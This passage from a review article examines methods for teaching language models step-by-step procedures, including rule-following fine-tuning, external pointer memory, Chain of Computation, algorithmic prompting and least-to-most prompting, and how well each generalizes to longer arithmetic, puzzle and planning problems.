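Hu and colleagues compare training with a scratchpad to teaching children addition by showing them examples without explaining the reason for each step. From 7 + 6 + 0 = 3, for example, the model has to infer that the 0 is the carry from the previous column. Their alternative, *Rule-Following Fine-Tuning*, puts the rule into the prompt as a short Python program that adds two numbers digit by digit. The model learns to quote each line of the program before applying it, then write the new values of the variables.

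For 59 + 13, the program stores each number as a list of digits. The model quotes the instruction that takes the last digit from a list, then writes the digit and the shortened list. After doing this for both numbers, it quotes "total=digit1+digit2+carry" and writes 12. The model can read what to look for in the quoted line instead of inferring it from the pattern of earlier steps.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on numbers of one to five digits. Llama-2-7B, from Meta, was trained on about 500,000 examples and reached 91.1% on nine-digit sums, while the same model trained on scratchpads stayed below 40%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, was fine-tuned on only 100 examples and averaged more than 95% on twelve-digit sums over five training runs, over 40 percentage points more than with scratchpads.

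The GPT-3.5 result is probably weaker evidence about learning addition than it seems. Even when it had to answer directly, GPT-3.5 got 46.2% of fifteen-digit sums right, so it could already add long numbers to some extent. A hundred examples may have been enough to show it a reliable format for doing so. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that following rules may be a general ability that models acquire in their original training, which would explain why the stronger model needed so many fewer examples.

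A hundred examples were also too few for a fair test of the scratchpad. GPT-3.5 did worse after training on 100 scratchpads than after training on 100 direct answers, possibly because the scratchpad starts with the last digit and the model was used to starting with the first. With 5,000 scratchpads it did much better.

Models trained with Rule-Following Fine-Tuning always chose the right instruction but sometimes carried it out wrongly. One model had to remove the last digit from the list [9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7] and removed the last two. Such copying errors became more common above nine digits. Reciting the rule keeps the model on the procedure, but it does not make the individual operations reliable, and it lengthens the trace in which the model must perform them.

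### Does rule-following carry over to new tasks?

In *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested whether practice in following many procedures helps language models follow new ones. Their method, Meta-RFFT (RFFT stands for Rule-Following Fine-Tuning), leaves the model's positional encoding unchanged. This is useful for existing models because, according to evidence the researchers cite, changing the encoding during fine-tuning can make length generalization worse.

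The researchers collected 88 tasks, 74 of them from LeetCode, a website with programming exercises. Each task repeats a simple operation, and its length is the number of repetitions or the size of the input. One task is to add up the digits of a number repeatedly until one digit is left, so that 987 becomes 24 and then 6. They left out tasks in which a single step would be hard, such as multiplying large integers.

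Training had two stages. In the first, Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters learned to recite and apply the rules of 76 tasks, at lengths of 1 to 15. In the second, they trained on one of the 12 remaining tasks at lengths of 1 to 5, with 1,000 examples of each length. The researchers then tested them on the new task at lengths of 6 to 30. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models in the second stage only, using direct answers, scratchpads or ordinary Rule-Following Fine-Tuning.

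As problems got longer, the 7-billion-parameter model lost accuracy more slowly after both stages than after any of the single-stage methods. The 32-billion-parameter model lost almost no accuracy, even at length 30. Ordinary Rule-Following Fine-Tuning had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than scratchpads or even direct answers, which also require less text.

Many of the errors were departures from the procedure, unlike those in the earlier addition experiment. Models left a loop too early, or stayed in it, repeating themselves until they ran out of space. The first stage of training reduced these errors considerably. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned from the other tasks how to keep track of repetitions.

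To check whether the two-stage models had only fitted the new task more closely, the researchers also stopped the second stage early, when these models fitted the training examples less well than the single-stage ones. The two-stage models still did better on longer problems. In another test, the researchers replaced the Python program for the digit-adding task with rules in ordinary English. The two-stage model kept its advantage at lengths of 12 to 30, so it had learned more than how to handle certain Python commands.

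The models could also use the ability without a second stage. After a first stage with some additional artificial tasks and worked examples in the training prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model did significantly better than the original model on a new LeetCode task when its prompt included just one worked example of that task.

This is good evidence that rule-following carries over between tasks, but the transfer to greater lengths is smaller than "trained on 5, tested on 30" suggests. The models had already practised loops of up to 15 repetitions in the first stage, so only lengths above 15 exceeded those in their rule-following training. Most of the new tasks also came from the same website as most of the old ones. The results could be quite different for an unfamiliar kind of rule, or for one whose individual steps are hard.

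### Memory outside the model

All of these methods make the model copy its working state into the trace, and copying accounts for much of the text and many of the errors. Another approach keeps the state in an external memory and lets the model read only what it needs.

Malach and colleagues did this for *state space models*. A transformer can look back at every token in its context, so the memory it uses grows with the text. A state space model such as Mamba compresses all earlier text into a memory of fixed size. This reduces the computation needed for long texts but limits what the model can do alone, because the memory has a fixed number of possible contents and long enough problems have more possible answers than that. Malach and colleagues prove that such a model must fail on many problems at that length, even if it writes out its reasoning first.

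Their remedy is a tool that lets the model place markers, called *pointers*, on a stored text. The model can move a pointer one token to the left or right and read the token there. Anything the model writes as working or as its answer is added to the stored text, where a pointer can reach it later, but its commands are not.

The model adds two numbers using steps that don't depend on how long the numbers are. It moves one pointer along until it reads the plus sign and another until it reads the equals sign, which brings each to the end of a number. It reads one digit from each number, writes their sum and the carry, and moves both pointers one place to the left, repeating this until neither number has any digits left. It then copies the digits of the result, which it has written in reverse, in the right order.

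Mamba learned this from numbers of up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. So did an LSTM, an older type of network that also has a fixed-size memory. An output counted as correct only if it included every prescribed step as well as the right answer. Both models went much further beyond their training length than the models in the Turing Program experiments did. Transformers trained on the same steps did not extend to longer numbers.

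Other versions of the experiment show that the result depended on the pointers. Mamba learned five-digit addition perfectly when it answered directly or could make one call to a calculator, but neither version extended to much longer numbers. When it had to predict what the pointers would read instead of getting this from a tool, it did poorly even on five-digit numbers. The tool handles part of the task, as the program that hid digits did for Anil and colleagues, but Malach and colleagues' models still have to decide where to move and when to stop.

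The approach also worked for multiplication by one- or two-digit numbers. After training on problems where the number being multiplied had up to ten digits, Mamba got every problem right at 1,000 digits. The transformer Pythia got 79% right at 20 digits with a one-digit multiplier, and 12% at 14 digits with a two-digit multiplier. On a logic task where the model could search the stored text for a variable's name, Mamba trained on problems with 10 variables and got 98% right with 1,000.

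Malach and colleagues also found that working in repeated small steps helped on a more realistic task, repairing a bug that affected several files of a computer program. They fine-tuned Mamba and Pythia on records of repairs to programs of up to 16 files. Some records came from two agents that followed fixed procedures programmed by the researchers. Mamba did better than Pythia on larger programs when trained on records from the agent that ran the code, changed a few files and ran it again. It failed on large programs when trained on records from the agent that read all the files first and then wrote all the changes. Mamba also did better than Pythia on larger programs when the records came from a language model that the researchers had told to change at most three files before running the code again.

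### Two procedures for the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three rods and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first rod to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the shortest solution. Malach and colleagues taught their models two procedures that both give the shortest solution.

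In the *iterative* procedure, the player moves the smallest disk on odd moves, always to the rod it was not on two turns ago. On even moves, the player makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The first move depends on whether the number of disks is even or odd. After each move, the model writes out the new position.

The *recursive* procedure builds long solutions from short ones. To move three disks, the player moves the top two out of the way, moves the largest disk, and puts the other two back on top. The model therefore writes the solution for one disk, uses it to write the solution for two, and so on. Each time, it copies the previous list of moves twice, swapping some of the rods, and puts the move of the largest disk between the two copies.

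The table gives the largest puzzle on which each model got more than 5% of solutions right, and the model's accuracy on that puzzle. Training puzzles had up to eight disks for the iterative procedure and up to seven for the recursive one.

| Model | Type | Iterative | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | State space | 12 disks (49%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 8 disks (100%) | 9 disks (83%) |
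| GRU | Recurrent | 8 disks (100%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| Pythia | Transformer | 8 disks (100%) | 7 disks (100%) |
| Mistral-style | Transformer | 8 disks (100%) | 8 disks (87%) |

For Mamba, the iterative procedure extended much further. Twelve disks take 4,095 moves, compared with 255 for eight. Writing out the twelve-disk solution takes more than 385,000 tokens, and a single wrong token made a solution count as wrong. But the 49% comes from the best of ten training runs, and the runs differed widely. The LSTM, the GRU and the Mistral-style model solved puzzles larger than those in training only with the recursive procedure, and Pythia didn't solve larger puzzles with either procedure. How far a procedure extends therefore depends on the model as well as on how the procedure is written.

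### A program that keeps track of the steps

In *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026), an ordinary program does even more of the work. The design, called *Chain of Computation*, runs a small transformer inside a loop and keeps a list of instructions in a memory outside the model. On each pass through the loop, the model receives only one instruction. It outputs any moves to make, any new instructions to store, and the number of the instruction to read next. The loop ends when that number is −1.

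For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers used the recursive procedure. An instruction to move two disks from rod A to rod C with the help of rod B leads to three new ones:

```
call(2, A, C, B)
    call(1, A, B, C)
    move(2, A, C)
    call(1, B, C, A)
```

With 15 disks, the first instruction is "call(15, A, C, B)", which leads to three more of the same form. The model still handles about as much text at a time as before, although the full solution has 32,767 moves. Malach and colleagues' recursive version made the model copy ever longer lists, whereas here the memory stores the unfinished work.

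The model solved an average of 92% of puzzles with 1 to 15 disks. Most failures came from arithmetic with numbers it had not seen in training, and these failures disappeared once the researchers handled the arithmetic separately. The researchers also replaced the numbered list with a *stack*, from which the program always takes the top instruction, so the model no longer had to work out which instruction came next. This version solved puzzles with up to 20 disks, the largest of which take more than a million moves.

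These figures do not measure length generalization in the same way as the 1,000-digit sums. In the 15-disk experiment, Futuhi and Sturtevant generated the instructions for puzzles of every size, trained the model on a random part of them and included the rest in the test. The model had so already seen instructions from large puzzles, though never a complete solution. On two other puzzles, Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) and the Pancake Puzzle (sorting a stack by flipping the top part of it), small models trained from scratch solved more than 99% of new problems, but these problems were the same sizes as those in training.

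Chain of Computation also keeps the model from losing track of a long trace, because the model is never given one. The model can still make a mistake within an instruction. In the version with a stack, it also does not choose the order of the steps. This may help someone who needs the procedure carried out correctly, but it means that a correct solution is evidence about the whole system, and only weak evidence of whether the model would keep to the procedure without the surrounding program.

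### When training on intermediate steps does harm

More detailed training on steps does not always help a model solve longer problems. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained small transformers that write no steps and instead pass their internal calculations repeatedly through the same block of layers. One task was to decide whether a path connects two points in a network, and each pass could carry information across only one link. Chen trained the models on their final output alone, reasoning that this would push them to develop a real multi-step process instead of learning shortcuts, and they succeeded on longer paths than those in training. Adding training signals for the intermediate passes consistently made all but the smallest models worse on longer paths. These passes produce lists of numbers inside the model rather than a procedure that people wrote out, so the finding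 applies only indirectly to scratchpads.

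## Algorithmic prompting

A prompt has room for only a few worked problems, so they must make the rule clear. Zhou and colleagues argue that a bare scratchpad leaves the rule unclear, and they designed the algorithmic prompt to make it less ambiguous.

### What a scratchpad leaves open

Their example is 182 + 376. A scratchpad for this sum shows a carry of 0 from the last column (2 + 6), a carry of 1 from the middle column (8 + 7) and a carry of 0 from the first (1 + 3 + 1). Someone who knows addition sees the rule, which is to carry 1 whenever a column adds up to more than 9. But other rules fit the same three columns. One is to carry 1 whenever one digit is odd and the other even. Another is to carry from the second column and no other. Any threshold from 8 to 14 would also fit in place of 9. (The false rules that the paper itself offers have the carries the wrong way round, but the argument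 doesn't depend on them.)

These rules soon give wrong results. The odd-and-even rule misses the carry in 9 + 7, and a threshold of 12 misses the carry in 6 + 5. A model could learn addition from a single scratchpad only if it already favoured the correct rule over all the others, and Zhou and colleagues did not think the models of 2022 would do so reliably.

### What the algorithmic prompt adds

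In an algorithmic prompt, every result comes with the calculation that produces it. Without its connecting words, the working for 29 + 57 looks like this:

```
FN=[2,9]. SN=[5,7]. FN[2]=9. SN[2]=7. C[2]=0.
9+7+0=16, 16>10, 16%10=6. A=[6]. (16-6)/10=1, C[1]=1.
FN=[2]. SN=[5]. FN[1]=2. SN[1]=5. C[1]=1.
2+5+1=8, 8<10, 8%10=8. A=[8,6]. (8-8)/10=0, C[0]=0.
```

FN and SN are the unused digits of the first and second numbers, A is the answer so far, and C is the carry. FN[2]=9 means the second digit of the first number is 9. The sign % gives the remainder after division, so 16%10 is 6.

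The carry is calculated by subtracting the remainder from the column's total and dividing by ten. For the last column this is (16 − 6)/10 = 1. The same formula works for every column, so the model does not have to infer when to carry. The full prompt also includes a count of the digits in each number, an explanation in words that every step removes the last digit of both numbers, and the reason for stopping, which is that no digits remain and the carry is 0.

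Zhou and colleagues compared this prompt with four others. A few-shot prompt gives only sums and their answers. A chain-of-thought prompt adds looser reasoning, for example turning 128 + 367 into 128 + 300 + 67, then 428 + 67, then 495. An instruction-only prompt describes the school method in general terms without working through a sum. The fourth is a scratchpad prompt in Nye and colleagues' format.

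### Addition up to 19 digits

The researchers tested Codex (code-davinci-002), an OpenAI model trained on code. The algorithmic prompt contained three sums, 128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145, whose answers have three to five digits. The researchers asked 2,000 questions with answers of up to 19 digits, spread evenly across answer lengths.

With the algorithmic prompt, Codex was nearly perfect over most of this range and still got 90.5% of the sums with 19-digit answers right. Percentages in the paper's error analysis imply that it got 78 of just under 2,000 sums wrong, or about 96% right overall. Accuracy with the few-shot, chain-of-thought and instruction-only prompts fell as the sums got longer. The few-shot prompt was the best alternative for sums with 19-digit answers, at 9.5%.

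The plain scratchpad did extremely badly as a prompt, even though models can learn from the same format through fine-tuning. Adding the equation for each digit and carry improved the results considerably. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the plain format was strict enough to keep Codex from answering in its usual way but not clear enough to show it the rule.

Strict ambiguity cannot fully explain this failure. The sums in the prompt include a column that adds up to 9 with no carry and one that adds up to 10 with a carry, which shows that carrying starts at 10. The sums also contradict the odd-and-even rule, because 8 + 2 produces a carry. A careful reader could have worked out the correct rule from the scratchpads, but Codex apparently needed it written out.

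An algorithmic prompt is also much longer than a few-shot prompt, and the extra length alone might help. On a mixture of addition and subtraction problems, the researchers added questions and answers to a few-shot prompt until it was as long as the algorithmic one, but this brought no improvement.

### Subtraction, multiplication and parity

The researchers wrote similar prompts for three other tasks. The table compares them with the best alternative for each task. Lengths refer to the list of ones and zeros for parity, and to the answer for the other tasks.

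| Task | Longest example in the prompt | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 digits | 19 digits | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 5 digits | 14 digits | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 6 digits | 7 digits | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Parity | 8 digits | 20 digits | 95.0% | 50.0% (chance) |

Codex's context window limited how long the addition, subtraction and multiplication problems could be. For parity, Zhou and colleagues chose a maximum of 20 digits to match the longest strings in results from Anil and colleagues. They also tried lists of up to 30 digits, and accuracy stayed at around 80%.

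Subtraction is harder because the right way to handle a column depends on which of the two numbers is larger. The taught procedure therefore goes through the digits twice. For 483 − 389, the first pass subtracts column by column and gives 1, 0 and −6. The second pass removes the negative digits, starting from the right. It adds 10 to −6 to get 4 and takes 1 from the middle column, which becomes −1. It then adds 10 to −1 to get 9 and takes 1 from the left column, which becomes 0. The answer is 094, or 94. If the leading digit is negative after the first pass, the procedure reverses all the signs and puts a minus sign in front of the result.

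For multiplication, the researchers relied partly on Codex's existing abilities. Codex could already multiply a single digit by a number of up to three digits, so the prompt treats that as one step. For 128 × 367, the model multiplies 367 by 8, 2 and 1, appends the necessary zeros and adds 2,936, 7,340 and 36,700. If one number has more than three digits, the model first splits it into groups. The examples contained at most one such split, but Codex correctly made several when a number required them. One of the two numbers was always below 1,000. The prompt helped a great deal, but the result is hardly a test of length generalization, since the longest answers had only one more digit than those in the examples.

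In the parity prompt, the model rewrites the list at each step without the digit it has just used, so the next digit is always at the front of the latest list. For the list 1 1 0 1 0, it takes the first 1, sets the running answer to 1, and writes 1 0 1 0. Rewriting the list makes the next digit easy to find without the outside program that Anil and colleagues used to hide the other digits.

### Did the model follow the procedure?

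Codex could rarely add numbers of this length without the written steps, so the steps contributed to the right answers. Zhou and colleagues also found that whenever the final answer to an addition problem was right, all the intermediate steps were right too.

This agreement comes partly from the format. The final answer repeats the list A, and a wrong digit or carry in any column normally ends up in that list. A model that wrote a wrong step could get the right answer only by correcting the error later or giving an answer that differed from its list. Codex evidently did neither, but addition offers few ways to reach a right answer through wrong steps.

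For a more direct test, the researchers planted errors in the prompt, lowering the second digit in a column's calculation by one and leaving everything else unchanged. The last column of 128 + 367, for example, read 8 + 6 + 0 = 15, although the line before it still gave the second digit as 7. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps contained such an error, and to nearly zero when all of them did.

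Zhou and colleagues conclude that Codex was following the algorithm in the prompt. If it had only copied the layout and filled in the numbers from its own knowledge of addition, the errors should have made little difference. In earlier work on other kinds of prompt, Min and colleagues (2022) reported that wrong answers in few-shot examples did little harm, and Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) reported the same for wrong patterns in chain-of-thought prompts.

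The collapse is good evidence that the content of the steps mattered. It is weaker evidence that Codex carried out the altered procedure, because the altered steps are inconsistent. A model that imitated them exactly would write a wrong digit in each equation but still give the correct total, as the examples do, so its final answers would be right. Given 128 + 367, a model that lowered each digit of 367 and then added correctly would start with 8 + 6 + 0 = 14 and answer 384. A model that could make no sense of the contradictions might write almost anything. The last two models would both have accuracy close to zero, but only the one that answered 384 would have followed the altered rule. The paper reports the accuracy but not the wrong answers, so we can't tell which of these happened.

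The small effect of scattered errors also has more than one possible explanation. Codex may have inferred the rule from the correct steps, which were the majority, or relied on what it had already learned about addition when the examples were inconsistent.

Other tests show that the prompt's effect depended partly on the model's earlier training. Removing most of the ordinary language and leaving symbols and keywords such as "Len" (for length) and "Max" lowered accuracy a little. Replacing these keywords with the meaningless "VBZ" and "UXO" lowered it further. Replacing them with "Str" and "Min", which have other meanings in programming, lowered it much more, although the worked steps stayed the same. The prompt therefore worked partly by supplying a new procedure and partly by triggering abilities the model already had. The subtraction procedure, with its negative digits and second pass,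 probably appears less often in ordinary text than long addition, so its 65.6% accuracy may be better evidence of learning from the prompt than the higher figure for addition.

None of these tests shows how the model gets from "8+7+0" to "15", a step the procedure doesn't break down further. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), three mid-sized models represent numbers internally as points on a kind of spiral and add them with a method similar to turning the hands of a clock. The study did not involve algorithmic prompts, but like Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, it shows that a model can get a correct sum without using school arithmetic. Following a taught procedure therefore means, at most, writing its steps in the prescribed order and using their results.

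### Which details mattered

Zhou and colleagues removed details from the addition prompt to test which ones mattered. One version gave the value of the carry without the formula for it. In another, the model did not rewrite the unused digits at each step, so it had to find the third digit of the original number, then the second, and so on. Both changes substantially lowered accuracy.

Rewriting the unused digits lets the model always take the last one instead of searching for a digit at a changing position. But the model has to copy the digits correctly, and slips in copying were the main source of error. In 54% of the wrong answers, Codex miscopied the unused digits of the second number at some point. It miscounted that number's digits in 24% and miscopied the answer so far in 22% (one trace can contain several errors). It never made a mistake in adding the two digits and the carry.

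The first error usually came early in the trace, when the most digits remained to be copied. Only about 4% of traces contained any error, so this is not simply because traces that went wrong early could not have their first error later. Anil and colleagues' fine-tuned models had also made early mistakes.

The early errors help explain why longer sums are harder for the model. At the start of a 19-digit sum, Codex has taken no steps yet, but it must copy far more digits than in any example in the prompt. By the end, it has taken more steps than in any example, but only a few unused digits remain, as in the examples. If every column were equally difficult, 90.5% accuracy on 19-digit answers would mean a per-step accuracy of about 99.5%, but Codex was less accurate than this on the early columns and more accurate on the later ones. A format that kept the lines short could therefore do better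 even with the same number of steps.

### Several procedures in one prompt

A useful model would have to choose between procedures and combine them. In the subtraction experiment, the prompt contained two addition examples and four subtraction examples, and the model had to choose the right procedure for each problem. Accuracy on addition was almost the same as with the addition-only prompt.

Removing the two addition examples made subtraction significantly worse. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that learning similar algorithms together helps. But accuracy recovered when they replaced the addition examples with two more subtraction examples, so the addition examples were only about as useful as the same number of subtraction examples. They also say that the combined prompt was difficult to write, and that prompts for many algorithms might need a more efficient approach.

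They then taught procedures that build on one another. To add three numbers, the model adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. To multiply 3 by 7, it rewrites the problem as 7 + 7 + 7. The prompt contained two examples of adding two numbers, one of adding three, and one of multiplication. On problems with answers of up to ten digits, Codex did much better with this prompt than with few-shot or chain-of-thought prompts. It also did much better than with a prompt that left out the two-number examples, so it benefited from seeing the simpler procedure separately.

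These figures exclude the many problems that did not fit into the context window. For those, the researchers kept the last completed step, deleted the earlier ones and let the model continue from there. This method solved some of them, and it is possible because each step contains everything the model needs for the next one, as in a Turing Program. Dividing the work between two copies of the model with different prompts gave better results. One copy broke the problem into ordinary sums and the other solved them, so the detailed working for each sum never entered the first copy's context. Accuracy on the whole set was then similar to the earlier accuracy on the problems that fitted.

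### Word problems and interference

The researchers also used the addition procedure in word problems, taking the 108 questions that require only addition from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. Their prompt had eight solved questions. Two solutions showed the full procedure for every sum, and the other six gave the sums directly. Each solution had a label marking its method, and the researchers could add either label to a new question to request that method.

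When Zhou and colleagues asked Codex for the full procedure, it became much worse at solving the problems, including working out what to add, an effect they call *interference*. When they asked for direct calculation, the long traces in the prompt did little harm. They suggest that informal reasoning relies on what a model learned in its original training, while the addition procedure requires it to follow strict instructions, and that the two are difficult to mix in one text. Having the model summarise its plan before calculating helped, but it was still much less accurate than with a similar prompt that left out the procedure.

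Codex also did not always follow the label. It wrote out the procedure for 86% of the questions whose label called for it.

Separating the two tasks worked better. One copy of Codex reasoned about the word problem and marked each sum it needed, a program passed the sums to a second copy that had the addition prompt, and the first copy continued with the results. To make the arithmetic matter, the researchers increased the numbers in 50 of the questions, so that the answers averaged 7.2 digits instead of 2.4.

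| | Second copy does the sums | One copy does everything |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 55.8% | 27.4% |
| Right choice of what to add | 57.7% | 70.6% |
| Sums right | 98.4% | 61.9% |

The share of correct final answers doubled. (*Teaching language models to reason algorithmically*, a summary for general readers by Zhou and Sedghi (2023), gives the gain as 2.3 times, which does not match the paper's figures.) The sums became almost perfectly reliable, but the first copy less often chose correctly what to add. The researchers attribute this to the markers it had to write around each sum. The difference is six or seven problems out of about 50, so it may be partly chance. The interference on the original 108 questions is better evidence that a procedure that works well in isolation can fail as part of a larger task.

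### Later models

We found no repeat of the addition experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. In the closest later test, from 2024, Hu and colleagues also tried their rule-following format as a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, without fine-tuning. They gave the model five examples with numbers of up to five digits and tested it on numbers of up to ten. On ordinary addition, the rule-following prompt did worse than a prompt whose examples showed only the answers.

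They repeated the test in base nine, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine. The rule-following prompt still worked well, but accuracy fell sharply with direct answers and scratchpads. They attribute this to GPT-3.5 having its own shortcuts for ordinary addition, which the written rules did not improve, but none for base nine. If they are right, algorithmic prompting helped Codex so much partly because Codex was bad at adding long numbers.

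Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether models infer rules from examples at all. They gave GPT-3.5 ten base-nine sums worked out on scratchpads, five chosen at random and five that differed from the test sum in a single digit. They then removed examples in different combinations and found that the similar ones contributed much more to its accuracy. The test covered only 14 sums, chosen because the examples had helped a lot with them. Similarity also can't explain the Codex results, because a prompt with three short sums contains nothing similar to a sum of 19 digits. But the experiment does support the argument that a plain scratchpad is a poor way to convey a rule.

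More recent models can add long numbers without being taught. *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?* (2025) reports that leading models got 73.8% to 99.8% of additions right, but accuracy dropped to as low as 7.5% when other symbols replaced the digits. Putting explicit addition rules in the prompt often lowered accuracy, sometimes by more than half. The published version, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* by Yan, Lu and colleagues, covers 12 models and numbers up to 2⁶⁴ (20 digits).

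This agrees with the result for GPT-3.5 on ordinary addition, but it does not show that an algorithmic prompt would fail on newer models. Stating a rule is different from working through examples with every step explained. Codex's accuracy also fell on longer sums when its prompt contained only instructions. A fair test would give recent models an algorithmic prompt for a task they cannot already do, such as addition with unfamiliar symbols.

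Other studies use different designs. *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2024) gave models descriptions of algorithms in ordinary language and found that GPT-4 could carry them out effectively. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested addition on Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, but asked only for the sum and taught no procedure. For multiplication, *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) combined structured prompts with training on the separate parts of the task. Accuracy rose significantly, including on similar tasks, but because the training changes the model's weights, the effect of the prompt alone is unknown.

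## Worked examples in command translation and block stacking

Two studies of worked examples outside arithmetic seem to contradict each other. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2023) used a handful of examples to teach a model to translate commands into actions, and the model got 99.7% of a set of long commands right. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) used examples to teach models to stack blocks, but the benefit of the examples soon faded once the stacks were taller than those shown.

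### Translating commands with least-to-most prompting

SCAN pairs over 20,000 commands in a very restricted form of English with the sequence of actions each one requires. For "look thrice after jump", the sequence is JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. "Walk opposite right" means turning right twice and then walking, and "walk around right" means turning right and then walking, repeated four times. Researchers usually train a model on part of the collection and test it on the rest. In the *length split*, the hardest version, the test commands require longer action sequences than the training commands.

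Least-to-most prompting has two stages. The model first breaks a problem into easier ones, following examples in its prompt. It then solves these in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next question. Given "jump around left thrice and walk opposite right", code-davinci-002 (the Codex model from the addition experiments) listed four shorter commands, translated them and then translated the whole:

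| Command | Translation |
|---|---|
| jump left | TURN LEFT + JUMP |
| jump around left | (TURN LEFT + JUMP) × 4 |
| jump around left thrice | (TURN LEFT + JUMP) × 4 × 3 |
| walk opposite right | TURN RIGHT × 2 + WALK |
| the whole command | (TURN LEFT + JUMP) × 4 × 3 + TURN RIGHT × 2 + WALK |

An ordinary program then expands the last line into 27 actions.

The least-to-most prompts contained 14 examples of translating a command and 8 of breaking one down. A chain-of-thought prompt used for comparison had the same 14 translations and explanations, but no examples of breaking commands down. On the length split, least-to-most prompting got 99.7% right, compared with 16.2% for the chain-of-thought prompt and 16.7% for a prompt with the translations alone. Two other OpenAI models got 76.0% and 60.7% with least-to-most prompting and 0% with the chain-of-thought prompt.

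In one chain-of-thought error, Codex translated "walk around right thrice" by repeating the turn and the walk three times instead of twelve, so it had skipped "around". Least-to-most prompting helps with such errors by making the model translate "walk around right" before it handles "thrice".

With least-to-most prompting, Codex mistranslated only 13 commands. In seven, it treated "after" as "and", which put the two halves in the wrong order. In the other six, it miscounted repetitions, for example writing × 9 where it needed 4 × 3.

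Codex also copied a mistake from the prompt but still translated the command correctly. While translating "jump around left", it wrote that it was repeating the output of "jump around left" four times, when it should have written "jump left". The prompt's worked example for "walk around left" contains the same mistake.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues also tested a task in which the number of steps grows further. The model receives a list of words and must join their last letters, so "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". Both prompts contained a list of two words and a list of three. The table gives Codex's accuracy on 500 lists of each length.

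| Words in the list | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

In the chain-of-thought format, the model writes down the last letter of each word and then joins them all at once, which gets harder as the list grows. In one failure, Codex correctly listed n, e, s and n but joined them as "ness". In the least-to-most format, the model adds one letter at a time to the previous result. A list of twelve words takes eleven such steps, so 74.0% accuracy means about 97% accuracy per step, compared with about 98% per step for four words. Each step was therefore almost as reliable in a long list as in a short one, and overall accuracy fell mainly because there were more steps.

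### Stacking blocks

Blocksworld is a standard test for planning programs. Lettered blocks stand on a table, some stacked on others, and the model must list the moves that produce a required arrangement. The model can pick up a block from the table, unstack one from another block, put a block down, or stack it on another. It can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top.

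Suppose B is on A, C is on the table, and the goal is a stack with B at the bottom, A in the middle and C on top. One solution is to unstack B and put it down, pick up A and stack it on B, then pick up C and stack it on A.

Stechly and colleagues wrote a series of prompts that went from general to narrow:

- The most general only added "let's think step by step" to the problem.
- The *progression proof* worked through two solved problems. Before and after every move it described the position of all the blocks, and it explained why the move was legal.
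- The *universal algorithm* demonstrated a procedure that solves any Blocksworld problem: put every block on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up.
- The *stacking prompt* demonstrated only the second half of that procedure, for problems in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. Its examples had two and three blocks.
- The *lexicographic prompt* was for stacks in alphabetical order, so the model could work out the next block from the alphabet.

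When the researchers tested each prompt on the kind of problem it was written for, worked reasoning meaningfully improved accuracy only on the narrowest kinds. They then tested most of the prompts on the same 261 single-stack problems, in which all the blocks started on the table. The stacks in the study had 3 to 20 blocks.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
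| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Solved problems without reasoning | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Progression proof | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

With every prompt, the models' accuracy dropped sharply as the stacks got taller, while a conventional planning program solved every problem. The researchers report that the examples helped only with a handful of blocks. They conclude that the models matched the pattern of the examples rather than learning a general procedure.

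The averages suggest that the failure was less complete. If the problems were spread fairly evenly over the different heights, GPT-4 could not have reached 59.3% by solving only stacks of three to five blocks. It must have solved a good number of taller ones too, although the prompt did not make it reliable on them.

The table also suggests that broader examples can help. The universal algorithm's examples started with blocks on top of one another, yet they raised GPT-4's accuracy from about 6% to 51% on problems where nothing needed unstacking. Claude 3 Opus did better with the universal algorithm than with the stacking prompt. The progression proof did badly, but its generality may not be the reason. It explains why each move is legal but not how to choose the next one, so a model could imitate it perfectly and still have no method for solving a new problem.

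### Did the outputs follow the demonstrated steps?

Stechly and colleagues used a program to check whether plans worked, but it did not check the models' written reasoning. In the paper's sample answers, GPT-4 follows the demonstrated steps in order. These are correct answers to problems with only three or four blocks, so they don't show what happened when models failed on taller stacks.

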